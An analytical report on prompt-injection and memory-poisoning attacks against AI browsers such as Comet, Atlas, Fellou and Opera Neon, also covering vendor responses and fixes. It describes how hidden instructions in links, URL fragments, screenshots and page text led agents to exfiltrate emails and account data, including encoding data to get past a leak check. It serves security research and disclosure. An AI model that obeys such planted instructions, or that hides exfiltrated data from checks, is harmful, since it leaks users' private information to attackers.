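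A web address can carry named settings, each with a value, and Perplexity's addresses had one called "collection". LayerX found that any value Perplexity's software didn't recognise made the assistant consult its memory instead of searching the web. This memory included material from earlier tasks, such as an email the assistant had helped to write or an appointment it had scheduled. LayerX doesn't explain why this happened. Perhaps the software fell back on the user's own data when it couldn't find the named collection, instead of showing an error message, which would have been safer.

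The Hacker News reports that the attacker's instruction was in the "collection" setting. LayerX says it was in the question, and that the setting only changed where the assistant looked for an answer. A filter that searched the setting for suspicious text would therefore have found nothing, because the setting could contain any meaningless word.

The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sent the link in an email or put it on a website, which could also redirect visitors to it without a click.
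2. The user opened the link, and Comet started a conversation with the attacker's question.
3. The assistant gathered the requested emails or calendar entries from its memory and from connected services.
4. Following the instruction, it encoded the data, turning readable text into a string of letters and digits.
5. It then wrote and ran a short program that sent the string to the attacker's server, where the attacker could decode it.

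The attack encoded the data because Perplexity checked outgoing data for sensitive information. The encoded data passed the check because it no longer looked like an email or an appointment, although anyone can reverse this standard encoding. Perplexity could make the check decode such strings first, but a language model can disguise text in many other ways. Limiting where the assistant's programs can send data would be a stronger defence.

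LayerX doesn't say where the program ran. It was written in Python, which browsers don't normally run, so it probably ran on Perplexity's servers. In that case, security software on the victim's network would have had little chance of detecting the transfer.

Comet treated the attacker's question as if the user had typed it, so Brave's advice to separate the user's request from page content would not have helped. A simpler precaution would have been to display the question and wait for the user to press Enter. Some people would have pressed it without reading, but they would have had a chance to see the question first. Researchers later exploited the same confusion between attacker and user input in Atlas's address bar.

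### What the victim must have shared

LayerX describes two tests. In one, the link made the assistant copy all the messages in an email account and send them to LayerX's server. In the other, it did the same with calendar invitations. Both tests required the user to have given the assistant access to those services through a connector, which Brave's attack had not needed.

Without connectors, an attacker could only get what the assistant had kept from earlier tasks. That was probably very little if the user had only asked Comet to summarise news articles, but it could include a difficult email to a lawyer if the user had asked Comet to rewrite one.

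LayerX is inconsistent about how much the attack could take from connected accounts. It reports copying every message, but its examples elsewhere cover only emails and appointments the assistant had helped create. Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025), based on an account by LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, also makes the narrower claim. That claim is safer because LayerX doesn't report how many messages reached its server or whether any were unrelated to earlier tasks.

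LayerX also says the memory holds credentials and passwords, and that a hijacked assistant could send emails or search a company's shared files. It doesn't describe testing any of these claims. Sending emails seems plausible if the assistant has permission to do so, but the claim about passwords needs more support than LayerX gives.

### Perplexity's changing account of the flaw

LayerX reported CometJacking to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". LayerX, which considered the flaw critical, published its findings on 4 October, two days after Perplexity made Comet free to everyone.

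On the day of publication, Security Boulevard reported instead that Perplexity considered a fix to be outside its control. This is hard to understand, because Perplexity designed both the links and the "collection" setting. Eshed is the only person the article cites, so the claim may reflect LayerX's understanding of Perplexity's view rather than a public statement by the company.

Three days later, Perplexity gave *Time* another account. In *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*, Perrigo (2025) reports that a spokesperson called LayerX's report poorly worded and said LayerX had not answered requests for clarification. The spokesperson also said that Perplexity "later identified the issue independently and patched it", and that nobody had ever exploited it.

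The claim of a patch is believable because the attack depended on how Perplexity's own software handled a link, which the company could change without making the model better at resisting instructions. But the statement gives no date for the patch, and LayerX doesn't report retesting the attack, so it's unclear whether the flaw was still open when Comet became free or when LayerX published its findings.

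Perplexity may also have had good reason to say that nobody had exploited the flaw. The links started conversations on its own service, so it could have searched its records for them. The spokesperson didn't tell *Time* whether it had.

The complaint about LayerX's wording is plausible, because its published report is unclear about the stolen data. But a week earlier, Perplexity's bug bounty programme had given the same verdict on another company's report, which was about HashJack.

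### HashJack: an instruction after the #

Many web addresses end with a # and a short label, together called a fragment. In a link to a long encyclopedia article, the fragment marks the section the browser should scroll to. The browser can do this by itself, so it doesn't send the fragment to the server when it requests the page. If the fragment doesn't match anything, the page usually opens at the top.

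An attacker can therefore take a bank's real address, add a # and an instruction, and send the link to a customer. The bank's server receives a request for the ordinary address, returns the ordinary page, and logs a normal visit. F5's *HashJack attack targets AI browsers and agentic AI systems* notes that firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, which inspect traffic for attacks, don't receive the text after the # either.

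Simonovich (2025), of the network security company Cato Networks, found in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* that Comet and two other products gave their assistants the full address of the open page as background for the user's question. Hurley (2025) reports in *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL* that Simonovich had previously tricked language models with long stories and decided to try a long address.

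Comet's model runs on Perplexity's servers, so the fragment must have reached Perplexity as part of the prompt. Cato's report says that fragments never leave the browser, but this is true only of traffic between the browser and the website. Perplexity could therefore filter out the fragment, although the bank could not. An email provider could also inspect the complete link before delivering the message.

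### Which assistants were affected

Cato tested six kinds of instruction on demonstration websites. One added a false support number to the assistant's answers, and another added a link to a fake login page. Others made the assistant invent good news about a share price, change the dose of a medicine or recommend unsafe software. The sixth tried to steal data. The results were:

| Assistant | False text in answers | Attacker's links | Data sent to attacker |
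|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Yes | Appeared as working links | Yes |
| Copilot for Edge (Microsoft) | Yes | Opened only after a confirmation | No |
| Gemini for Chrome (Google) | Yes | Often led to a Google search instead | No |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | No | No | No |

In the data theft test, the user looked at transactions on a demonstration bank site and asked Comet whether they qualified for a loan. Comet opened an address on the attacker's server in the background and attached the account name and number, the transaction history, and the user's email address and phone number. Cato did not take data from a real bank, but idle-session limits and phone approval for transfers would not have prevented this kind of theft, because the user was already logged in and viewing the account.

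Copilot and Gemini didn't open addresses on their own in these tests, so an attacker had to rely on the user believing a false answer or following a link. This limits the harm, but someone who asks about a medicine on a genuine pharmaceutical website has good reason to trust the answer, and a wrong dose can hurt them without any further action by the assistant. These products also had far more users. Simonovich cites an estimate of 274 million for Edge, while Comet then had a few hundred thousand testers.

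Simonovich explains in Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* that Claude for Chrome resisted the attack because it had no direct access to the fragment. He doesn't explain why Atlas resisted it. Cato tried the same instructions on Atlas as on the other products, and wording that works on one model may fail on another, so Atlas's resistance is weaker evidence of protection than Claude's. Cato gives no success rates for the affected assistants.

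### How the three vendors responded

Cato reported HashJack to Perplexity on 30 July 2025, five days after Brave reported its Reddit attack. It couldn't reach the company, so on 14 August it opened a case through Bugcrowd, a service that handles bug reports for vendors. Bugcrowd closed the case on 19 August as "Not Applicable", saying it couldn't identify a security impact. Two days later, Cato supplied more examples. Bugcrowd reopened the case and marked the attack as reproducible, but nothing further happened for seven weeks.

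On 10 October, Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the report and gave it the highest priority. This was six days after LayerX published CometJacking and three days after *Time* printed Perplexity's promise to prevent such "miscommunication". The publicity may well have led the company to revisit reports it had dismissed, though Simonovich doesn't say why it reconsidered. Perplexity applied a first fix on 27 October and a final one on 18 November, 111 days after the original report. Cato published a week later.

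Perplexity's handling of the HashJack report suggests that poor wording was not the only reason it rejected CometJacking. In both cases, the reviewers failed to see how an instruction in a link could harm a user. Perplexity reopened Cato's case after receiving more examples, so a clearer report from LayerX might have helped. But Perplexity then took no action on a reproducible attack for weeks.

Microsoft acknowledged Cato's report on 20 August, the day it arrived, and confirmed the problem on 12 September. It reported a fix on 27 October. It told Cato that it had also looked for similar variants and dealt with them. Help Net Security lists version 142 of both Edge and Comet as the first fixed releases.

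Google declined to treat HashJack as a vulnerability. A Chromium engineer reproduced the behaviour two days after Cato's report of 23 August. But Google accepted only a minor related bug, in which some links in Gemini's answers skipped the usual redirect to a Google search. In October, a second Google team marked HashJack "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". The issue was still unresolved when Cato published on 25 November, and Google didn't respond to Hurley's request for comment.

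Simonovich told Help Net Security that Google regards misleading answers as social engineering, even when an outsider controls them, because they don't break a security boundary. That distinction is defensible for Gemini as Cato tested it, since the assistant gave bad advice but took no action and sent out no data. It is less convincing from the user's side, because the false advice appears in Google's own assistant next to a site the user trusts.

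The distinction becomes harder to maintain once an assistant can act. Google's account of security for agentic browsing in Chrome describes limiting the agent to websites relevant to the task and asking the user to confirm critical steps. A separate model, isolated from untrusted content, also vets the agent's actions. Although these measures are not a response to HashJack, limiting the agent to relevant websites could have blocked the request that Comet sent to Cato's server, because an unknown address has nothing to do with a question about a loan.

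### How links differ from hidden page text

An attacker who uses a link doesn't need to place any text on a website, so a moderator can't stop the attack by deleting a comment. In Brave's attack, the attacker had to post a comment in a thread that a Comet user would ask the assistant to summarise. In Trail of Bits' audit, which found four techniques that could extract private information from Gmail, the attacker controlled the page. However, a link attack only works if someone opens the link, whereas a busy thread attracts readers anyway.

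CometJacking only needed the user to click the link. HashJack also needed the user to ask the assistant something, and Simonovich thinks this makes widespread exploitation unlikely. It's a smaller obstacle for a targeted attack, because the attacker can choose a page that people often have questions about, such as a bank's loan terms, and write an instruction that works with whatever they ask.

Checking where a link leads before clicking is of little use here, because a HashJack link really does lead to the bank and a CometJacking link presumably led to Perplexity. A careful user might suspect a long address or notice readable instructions in it, though Help Net Security notes that an attacker can disguise them. Eshed told Perrigo that AI browsers could revive kinds of attack that had "gone nearly extinct". CometJacking supports his claim, because decades of browser development have made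 it fairly safe to click on an unfamiliar link.

Attacks through links are easier to prevent than attacks through hidden page text. An assistant has to read a page to summarise it, so a vendor can't just remove the page text from the prompt, but the assistant usually doesn't need the URL fragment. Exceptions include Gmail, which uses fragments to record which folder or message is open, but a vendor could allow short labels like these and remove everything else. Perplexity's claims to have fixed CometJacking and HashJack are therefore more credible than its claim to have fixed the flaw behind Brave's attack.

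If a fix covered only the fragment (the part of a web address after the #), an attacker could try putting the instruction in a query parameter before the #, because many websites ignore parameters they don't recognize. Unlike a fragment, this text would reach the site's server, which could record or block it, but an assistant that read the full address would still receive it.

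## Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon: Brave's second round of findings

On 21 October 2025, hours after OpenAI launched Atlas (Fortune, 2025), Brave published a new attack on Comet that placed the instruction in an image. The post also described an attack on Fellou, an agentic browser from a smaller company. Brave withheld a third attack, on Opera Neon, until the end of the month. Brave's researchers argued that indirect prompt injection was a problem for all agentic browsers.

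### Comet: an instruction in a screenshot

Comet users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an image with instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice the text, but Comet extracted it and passed it to the model with the user's question, without distinguishing between the two.

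Willison describes the demonstration in a blog post with the same title. The image was a photograph of a yellow wall with shuttered windows, and the user asked who the author was. The agent opened the user's account page on Perplexity's website and found the user's email address. It then opened a URL on the researchers' server with the email address added to the end. The user had to be logged in to Perplexity, but not to Gmail or Reddit.

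An email address alone is of little use to an attacker, and Brave took this attack no further. But the Reddit attack had also begun by fetching the address from the account page. Whatever Perplexity changed in August did not stop a hijacked agent from opening that page in October while answering an unrelated question.

A filter on page text would not have caught the instruction, because the words in Brave's image were only a pattern of slightly different colours. Such a filter checks the characters in the page's code for suspicious wording or for formatting that hides text, such as white letters on a white background. The attacker might not need their own website, because many sites let users upload pictures.

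Filtering the screenshot is harder, and the difficulty depends on how Comet reads it. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code is closed. If they are right, Perplexity could check the extracted text before the model received it. If the model instead reads words in the image directly, as many models can, there is no extracted text to check. Perplexity would then have to run its own text recognition on every screenshot, and an attacker could look for lettering that the model can read but the filter misses.

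Removing the agent's tools would be more reliable. The agent doesn't need to open a web page to answer a question about a picture's author from the picture itself. The drawback is that some users want help that requires tools, such as finding out where to buy the jacket in a photo.

The attack also required more from the user than the Reddit attack, which took a single click. The user had to take a screenshot that included the image and then ask about it. An attacker could make this more likely by choosing a picture that people want identified, such as an unsigned painting.

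### Fellou: a request to open a page

Fellou resisted some hidden instructions but treated a page's visible text as trusted input. When a user asked it to go to a website, the browser sent the page's content to the model. Chaikin and Sahib were surprised that this happened without the user asking for a summary. An agent may need to read the page to decide whether it has finished its task.

In Brave's demonstration, the user asked Fellou to open a page on the researchers' site. The page contained instructions for the agent to follow when someone asked for a summary, which the user had not done. According to Willison, Fellou's sidebar showed the agent reasoning that the instructions were about summarising the page, but the agent followed them anyway. It opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, read the subject line of the latest email, and sent it to the researchers' server as part of a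 web address.

Willison considered this attack worse than the Comet one, and it did require less from the user. It also reached a mailbox, where even subject lines can be sensitive because some services put login codes in them. The instructions were visible, but by the time the user could read them on the open page, the agent had already read them.

In Brave's description of the attack, the user asks the assistant to open the page. Brave doesn't report that typing the address into the browser would have had the same effect, so Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* goes too far in reporting that a visit could trigger the attack without any explicit use of the assistant.

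### Opera Neon: transparent text

Opera released Neon on 30 September 2025, according to AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon*, and advertised it for tasks such as filling in forms, placing orders and replying to emails. Neon was still in early access when Brave reported its attack two weeks later. In a post that October, Opera (2025) listed prompt injection among the known threats to agentic browsers.

In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack that closely resembles the Reddit attack. They put instructions in a web page and made the text fully transparent. When the user asked for a summary, Neon processed the page's entire code, including the transparent text. The agent then went to the user's Opera account page, copied the email address and sent it to the researchers' server. Chaikin and Sahib say the same method could take card details from someone logged in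 to a bank, but they didn't demonstrate this.

A filter that removes transparent text would have stopped this version but not the attack on Fellou, which worked with visible instructions.

Opera rated the flaw as low-risk. Its security team could reproduce the attack in only 10 per cent of attempts, and it noted that an attacker had to lure the user to a particular page and the user then had to give the right command. The low success rate is a reasonable point, though a page with many visitors could make up for it. The need for the right command is a weaker one, because that command was a request for a summary, one of the most common things people ask of these assistants. Opera also credited protections built into Neon but did not name them.

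Opera doesn't say how many attempts it made, but its figure is the only success rate that either Brave or a vendor gives for these three attacks. The rate also affects how much a retest can prove. If an attack works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35 per cent of the time, even if the flaw remains. A tester would need 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Brave retested Neon after the repair and wrote that the flaw "appears to be patched", but didn't report the number of runs. The attack may have worked more often on Brave's machines, in which case fewer runs would have been enough.

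### The timelines and the fixes

| Browser | Reported to vendor | Brave published details | Vendor's reply | Documented fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 1 October 2025 | 21 October | None recorded | None |
| Fellou | 20 August 2025 | 21 October | None recorded | None |
| Opera Neon | 14 October 2025 | 31 October | Closed on 17 October, taken up again on 20 October | Live on 20 October, retested by Brave |

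Brave reported the screenshot attack to Perplexity the day before Comet became free to everyone, and gave notice the next day that it would publish. Perplexity had twenty days before Brave published the details, while Fellou had sixty-two.

Willison said at the time that Brave's post left it unclear whether either company had fixed its flaw. By July 2026, Brave had still not added a fix to either timeline. Perplexity may have fixed its flaw without announcing it. There is more reason to doubt that Fellou did, because LayerX sent the company a report about a different attack on 30 October 2025, and eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* lists no response to that one either.

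Opera's repair is much better documented. Brave filed its report through Bugcrowd and said it would publish on 21 October. Three days later, the report was closed as "Not Applicable". Opera says the system rejected it as a placeholder because it lacked detailed written steps for reproducing the attack, though it did contain a detailed demonstration. Opera's staff found the report during a routine check of rejected reports on 20 October, the day before Brave planned to publish. They asked Brave to wait and had a fix running less than eleven hours after the discovery.

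Brave's researchers confirmed early the next morning that their attack no longer worked. When Brave later published the Comet and Fellou findings, it withheld details of this attack, which Opera had already blocked. Opera published its own account on 23 October, eight days before Brave did. Opera didn't explain what the fix changed, but said its team had considered separating the user's prompt from website content more clearly.

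In August 2026, Chaikin spoke about Comet, Atlas and Opera's browser at the security conference Black Hat. The security company Aviatrix reported in a summary that all three remained vulnerable to prompt injection despite measures such as labelling web content and asking for the user's approval. This doesn't mean that the original attack on Neon works again.

### Does the problem affect every agentic browser?

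Chaikin and Sahib call indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". By the end of October, Brave had published working attacks on three browsers. Brave doesn't say how many others it tried, or whether any resisted. Even three browsers picked at random would all be vulnerable one time in eight if only half the browsers on the market were. Brave probably didn't pick at random, since researchers tend to publish the attacks that work.

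The shared mechanism supports Brave's claim better than the number of browsers it tested. The injected instructions reached the model through an image in Comet, visible text in Fellou and transparent text in Neon. All three browsers combined those instructions with the user's request and let the model act on the result. Any browser that does both is exposed to some degree.

In June 2026, Brave extended the argument to two products that aren't browsers. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes an attack on Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets other companies' AI agents use the web. When asked to summarise a page, Tabstack followed invisible instructions to paste the conversation into an attacker's form and submit it. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* confirms the flaw and describes new isolation measures, and Brave verified the fix. The other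 product, Cotypist, suggests the next words as a person types on a Mac. Instructions in a local document could change its suggestions or make it suggest the user's login details, but the user had to press a key to accept a suggestion, and the program couldn't take actions on its own.

Later tests by other companies support the broad claim. In June 2026, LayerX made public an attack in which a web page presented the theft of login details as a step in a game. The attack worked on all six AI browsers and extensions that LayerX tested, including Comet, Fellou and Atlas, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The login details were in a harmless test file. That August, the security company Zenity presented successful attacks on all five products it had tested, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026). These companies also chose their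 own targets, but between them they covered the main products on the market.

Some agentic browsers resisted attacks better than others in these tests. Zenity's researchers couldn't get Gemini in Chrome to interfere with local files, and could only get it to open a malicious address by splitting the address into pieces for Gemini to reassemble. HashJack had failed against Atlas and Claude for Chrome. In the University of Washington study, four of seven browsers offered ways around the same-origin policy, while the other three had stronger protections. Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026) names those three as Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Brave's own assistant, Leo. Firefox's assistant also had the fewest capabilities.

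The Washington study tested for one kind of weakness, so a browser that did well in it could still be vulnerable to others. Copilot in Edge did well, but Zenity used a calendar invitation to send Copilot to a website that ran malware. According to Origo, Perplexity and OpenAI disputed the study, saying the researchers hadn't demonstrated a complete attack. That objection is fair for Comet but not for Atlas.

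Brave had a commercial reason to publicise flaws in rival browsers, and its October posts include no test of Leo. But its warning also applied to the agentic browsing it was preparing to offer to about 100 million users. Chaikin and Sahib wrote that agentic browsing would remain "inherently dangerous" until the whole category became safer. In the meantime, they advised vendors to keep it separate from ordinary browsing and to let an agent open websites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks. Under that rule, Fellou could have opened the researchers' page but not the user's Gmail.

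## Atlas: hidden document text, clipboard tampering and forged memories

Within a week of Atlas's launch on 21 October 2025, researchers had published attacks using hidden text in a Google Doc, a web page button that replaced the user's clipboard, and a forged request to ChatGPT's memory. The Google Doc attack was an indirect prompt injection, like Brave's attacks on Comet. The clipboard attack gave the model no instructions. The memory attack planted instructions through a type of weakness that existed long before websites used AI.

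### "Trust No AI"

On launch day, a security researcher who goes by P1njc70r posted a screenshot of a Google Doc that contained an instruction in barely legible grey text. When the user asked ChatGPT to summarise the document, it replied "Trust No AI", according to Tangermann in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*. The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the attack.

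This shows that a stranger's text could replace Atlas's answer, but not that it could do anything else. ChatGPT didn't open another page, send any data or touch an account. The attack may also have been easier because the instruction was harmless. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, and a request to print three words doesn't look malicious. The same document might have failed if it had told ChatGPT to forward the user's email.

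A real attacker would want a less conspicuous answer. For instance, a job applicant could share a CV with a hidden instruction for the assistant to recommend them. This would probably work about as well, because it also changes only the text of the answer. It would mislead only an employer who relied on the summary without reading the CV, but people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the document.

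Johann Rehberger, another AI security researcher, told The Register that carefully written web content could also make Atlas use its tools, although OpenAI's safeguards made this harder. Tangermann quotes this warning but does not describe a demonstration.

### A button that replaced the clipboard

On 22 October, an ethical hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a video of an attack on the clipboard, where a computer keeps copied text until the user pastes it. He had changed his own website so that every button copied a phishing link to the clipboard, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025). If Atlas's agent clicked one of these buttons during a task, the link replaced whatever the user had copied.

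Many legitimate websites have a button that copies something to the clipboard, such as a discount code or a few lines of a program. Browsers generally let a page do this only after a click. In Atlas, a click by the agent was enough, and the agent shared a clipboard with the user.

The agent's only part in the attack was to click the button. Pliny explained that the agent normally sees the text that passes between it and the user, and that OpenAI had clearly trained it to recognise prompt injections. But the phishing link was in JavaScript that ran when someone clicked the button, and the agent never saw it. Better training against hostile instructions would not have helped, because the attack did not give the model any instructions.

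Some coverage misses this difference. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) lists the demonstration among prompt injections. Two months later, Fortune (2025) wrote that words hidden in a "clipboard link" could manipulate the agent's behaviour. But the link was meant for the user, and the agent clicked the button as part of its ordinary work.

Clicking the same button would also have replaced a person's clipboard contents, but they would know they had just used an unfamiliar site and might notice a message saying it had copied something. A user who has handed a task to the agent may be working in another tab and never see the page.

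The attack harms the user only if they then paste without copying anything else first. For example, they might copy a web address, let the agent work for a minute, and then paste what they think is the same address into a new tab. Pressing Enter would take them to a phishing site, where they might enter a password and a login code. Android Authority overstates the risk by saying that a user is "compromised" at the next paste, because they would still have to open the link and enter their details. A careful user might notice the wrong address before pressing Enter.

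Other replacements would be harder to notice. Pliny mentioned people who copy and paste for coding, data entry, banking or trading, and few of them would spot a changed account number in a payment form. An attacker might also replace the clipboard's contents with a disguised command for the agent. The same month, the security company NeuralTrust showed that if a user pasted such text into the address bar, Atlas could mistake it for the user's own request (Tangermann, *Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI’s New AI Browser*).

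When Nolan asked about the attacks, OpenAI pointed to a launch statement in which its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. On 28 October, six days after Pliny's post, OpenAI released a version of the browser that gave agent tasks "an isolated clipboard" separate from the user's, according to its release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026). The notes don't mention Pliny or an attack, but the change addresses his demonstration, because a link copied by the agent's click should no longer appear when the user pastes.

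This fix is more reliable than training the model to avoid suspicious buttons, because it works even if the agent clicks one. The agent could still paste a malicious link from its own clipboard during a task, but the link wouldn't affect the user's later work.

### Tainted Memories

On 27 October, LayerX, which had earlier disclosed CometJacking, reported that a malicious web page could write instructions into ChatGPT's memory. It named the attack Tainted Memories. The flaw was in ChatGPT itself, and LayerX says it affected people who used ChatGPT in any browser, although the company presented it as the first vulnerability in Atlas.

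ChatGPT's memory is a collection of notes about the user, such as their name, dietary preferences, current projects or the kind of response they want. OpenAI introduced it in February 2024 so that people wouldn't have to repeat themselves in every chat. Tenable, another security company, found that the notes go into the prompt with OpenAI's standing instructions and that the model processes them before each response. Atlas's browser memories were a separate feature.

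The attack reached these notes through cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which one site makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request to another site. For example, someone logged in to an online shop might open a malicious page in another tab. A script on that page immediately submits a hidden form asking the shop to change the account's email address. The browser sends the shop's cookie with the request, so the shop treats it as coming from the logged-in customer and changes the address.

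The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to read the shop's reply. Websites usually protect themselves by including a secret code in their forms and rejecting any request without it, since a page on another site can't read the code. They can also mark their login cookies so that browsers leave them out of requests from other sites.

LayerX describes the attack on ChatGPT in these steps:

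1. The user is logged in to ChatGPT, so the browser holds a login cookie or a similar credential.
2. The user clicks a link and lands on the malicious page.
3. The page makes the browser send a forged request to ChatGPT, with the user's credentials attached.
4. ChatGPT treats the request as the user's, and the attacker's instructions end up in its memory.
5. When the user next asks ChatGPT something, the planted instructions influence the answer.

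LayerX withheld the technical details to keep attackers from copying the method, so its account doesn't fully explain step 4. The forged request may have written the note directly, or it may have started a chat containing an instruction for ChatGPT to remember something. LayerX also doesn't say which of the usual CSRF protections was missing.

The model receives the planted note alongside the user's own notes, perhaps weeks after the user closed the malicious page, so marking web pages as untrusted would not help. The same was true of CometJacking. Brave's Reddit attack, by contrast, lasted only for the task in which the agent read the comment.

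The note is also saved to the user's account, so someone who clicks a bad link on a home computer can get altered answers at work the next day if they use the same account there. The note stays until the user deletes it in ChatGPT's settings, according to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025). Deleting it is easy, but most people have no reason to check their saved memories.

### What the planted memory did

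LayerX demonstrated the effect on an Atlas user who was "vibe coding", which means describing a program in general terms and letting the AI write it. After the attack, the user asked ChatGPT for a script, and ChatGPT wrote one that would also fetch code from the attacker's server. Someone who ran the script without reading it would have run the attacker's code too.

In LayerX's demonstration, ChatGPT wrote the code and the user had to run it. LayerX writes in its summary that the tainted memories can "execute remote code", which could be misread to mean that asking ChatGPT a question is enough. Many people who code with ChatGPT run what it writes, so the danger is real for them. Someone who only asks ChatGPT for recipes would not be exposed to it. An attacker could presumably plant a memory that made ChatGPT recommend a fraudulent website to that person, but LayerX doesn't report trying this.

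In LayerX's example, ChatGPT added a warning about the script, though LayerX says the warning is easy to miss in the surrounding text. LayerX also says ChatGPT may block other attempts altogether. These statements are hard to reconcile with two of LayerX's stronger claims. Its report says that ChatGPT "will be compelled" to carry out instructions in its memory, and its head of research, Michelle Levy, told The Hacker News that normal prompts could trigger harmful behaviour "without tripping meaningful safeguards". LayerX doesn't report how often ChatGPT complied, warned or refused.

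The planted note also should not have directly affected Atlas's agent mode because, according to OpenAI's notes for the launch version, the agent could not read or write ChatGPT memories. If that limit worked, a planted note could change what ChatGPT wrote in a chat but could not make the agent open the user's mailbox. LayerX claims that the attack can give someone control of the user's browser, but it doesn't discuss this limit.

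### OpenAI's response and other ways into the memory

LayerX says it reported the flaw to OpenAI but doesn't give the date or mention a reply. The Hacker News published no comment from OpenAI, which doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed or disputed the finding. If LayerX discovered the flaw while testing Atlas, OpenAI had less than a week's notice before publication. But the flaw affected ChatGPT in every browser, so LayerX could have found it earlier.

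OpenAI's release notes for Atlas list no such fix up to 10 March 2026. This is weak evidence that the flaw stayed open, because ChatGPT's servers accepted the forged request and OpenAI could have fixed them without updating the browser. The fix should have been fairly simple, since the usual CSRF protections don't depend on the model's judgement. Whether OpenAI made it still matters after the end of Atlas, because ChatGPT's memory is still in use.

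Attackers could also plant false memories in ChatGPT without forging requests. Before LayerX's report, Rehberger had used a prompt injection to plant one in ChatGPT's Mac app. It made the app send later conversations to his server, and OpenAI introduced a partial fix, according to TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data*. Tenable planted memories using text that an attacker could post in the comments of a news site or blog. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists that flaw as unpatched and says the planted memories could leak the user's other memories.

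In these attacks, the model read hostile text and saved it, so there was no forged request for OpenAI to reject. Showing users each new note and asking them to approve it would protect more generally, but it would interrupt ordinary chats, and users who saw the question often might stop reading it.

### Why LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed

LayerX gives two reasons why Tainted Memories was more dangerous in Atlas than in other browsers. Atlas users were logged in to ChatGPT by default, so their browser always held the credentials the forged request needed. LayerX also found that Atlas blocked very few malicious pages, so its users were more likely to reach the page that sent the request.

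The first reason is valid, but it only slightly distinguishes Atlas from other browsers. OpenAI asked users to sign in when they first opened Atlas, and an incognito window logged them out temporarily. People who use ChatGPT daily in Chrome also tend to stay logged in. The difference is largest for occasional users, who might have no ChatGPT session open in another browser.

The second reason rests on a test in which LayerX opened 103 malicious pages from real attacks in Atlas, with only the browser's built-in protection. Atlas stopped 6 of them, or 5.8 per cent. LayerX's earlier test of Comet and other browsers used the 100 most recent phishing pages reported on public tracking sites such as OpenPhish and PhishTank. The table compares the results of that earlier test with the figures LayerX gave when it reported on Atlas.

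| Browser | Stopped in the earlier test | Figure given in the Atlas comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 54% | 53% |
| Chrome | 47% | 47% |
| Dia | 46% | 46% |
| Comet | 7% | 7% |
| Genspark | 7% | 7% |
| Atlas | Not yet released | 5.8% |

Dia and Genspark are AI browsers from smaller companies. LayerX explains that Dia did almost exactly as well as Chrome because it used the same Google Safe Browsing list. Comet's 7 per cent came entirely from pages with faulty encryption certificates, which browsers flag whether or not the page is fraudulent. Comet's settings showed Safe Browsing as switched on, but LayerX didn't see it block any pages. This may explain why Guardio got no warning when it opened a live phishing page in Comet.

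### How much the phishing test can show

The gap between Atlas and Chrome is too large to be due to chance, even with only about a hundred pages per browser. Atlas's difference from Comet is too small to be meaningful, because a different result on one page would nearly eliminate it.

LayerX doesn't say whether it also opened the 103 pages in Chrome and Edge. The figures for those two browsers are so close to the earlier ones that LayerX may have reused the earlier results. That would make the comparison less fair, because phishing pages often disappear within hours and Google's list takes time to add new ones. A browser that opens a page a day later is more likely to block it. Still, timing is unlikely to explain why one browser stopped about half the pages and another almost none.

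LayerX claimed, based on these results, that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable" than users of Chrome or Edge, but the results don't support that wording. Atlas let through 94 per cent of the pages, compared with 53 per cent for Chrome and 47 per cent for Edge. That is roughly 1.8 times as many as Chrome and twice as many as Edge. The 90 per cent figure seems to come from the number of pages stopped, since Atlas stopped 89 per cent fewer than Edge.

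The test also measured only whether the browser showed a warning before the page opened. It didn't measure whether ChatGPT would recognise a scam or obey hidden instructions, or how many people would have reached a page built for Tainted Memories. An attacker would probably use a new address for such a page, and in LayerX's earlier test, none of the browsers blocked a new phishing page. Chrome's better blocking would therefore have protected its users mainly after someone had reported the page.

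LayerX sells a browser extension that blocks phishing, so it had a commercial reason to show that browsers need one. Its earlier report gives the product's accuracy on phishing pages as 98 per cent and ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. The report omits how many legitimate pages the product blocked by mistake, which makes the 98 per cent hard to judge, because a filter that blocked every page would score 100 per cent. LayerX also chose the test pages.

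These are better reasons to doubt the score of LayerX's product than to doubt the low scores of Atlas and Comet. Anyone with a list of reported phishing pages could have repeated the test while Atlas was available, so LayerX would have risked being caught if it had invented such a large gap. OpenAI's release notes up to March 2026 list no new phishing protection. People who have since moved to ChatGPT's extension for Chrome presumably get Chrome's warnings.

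## Atlas: text that looks like a web address

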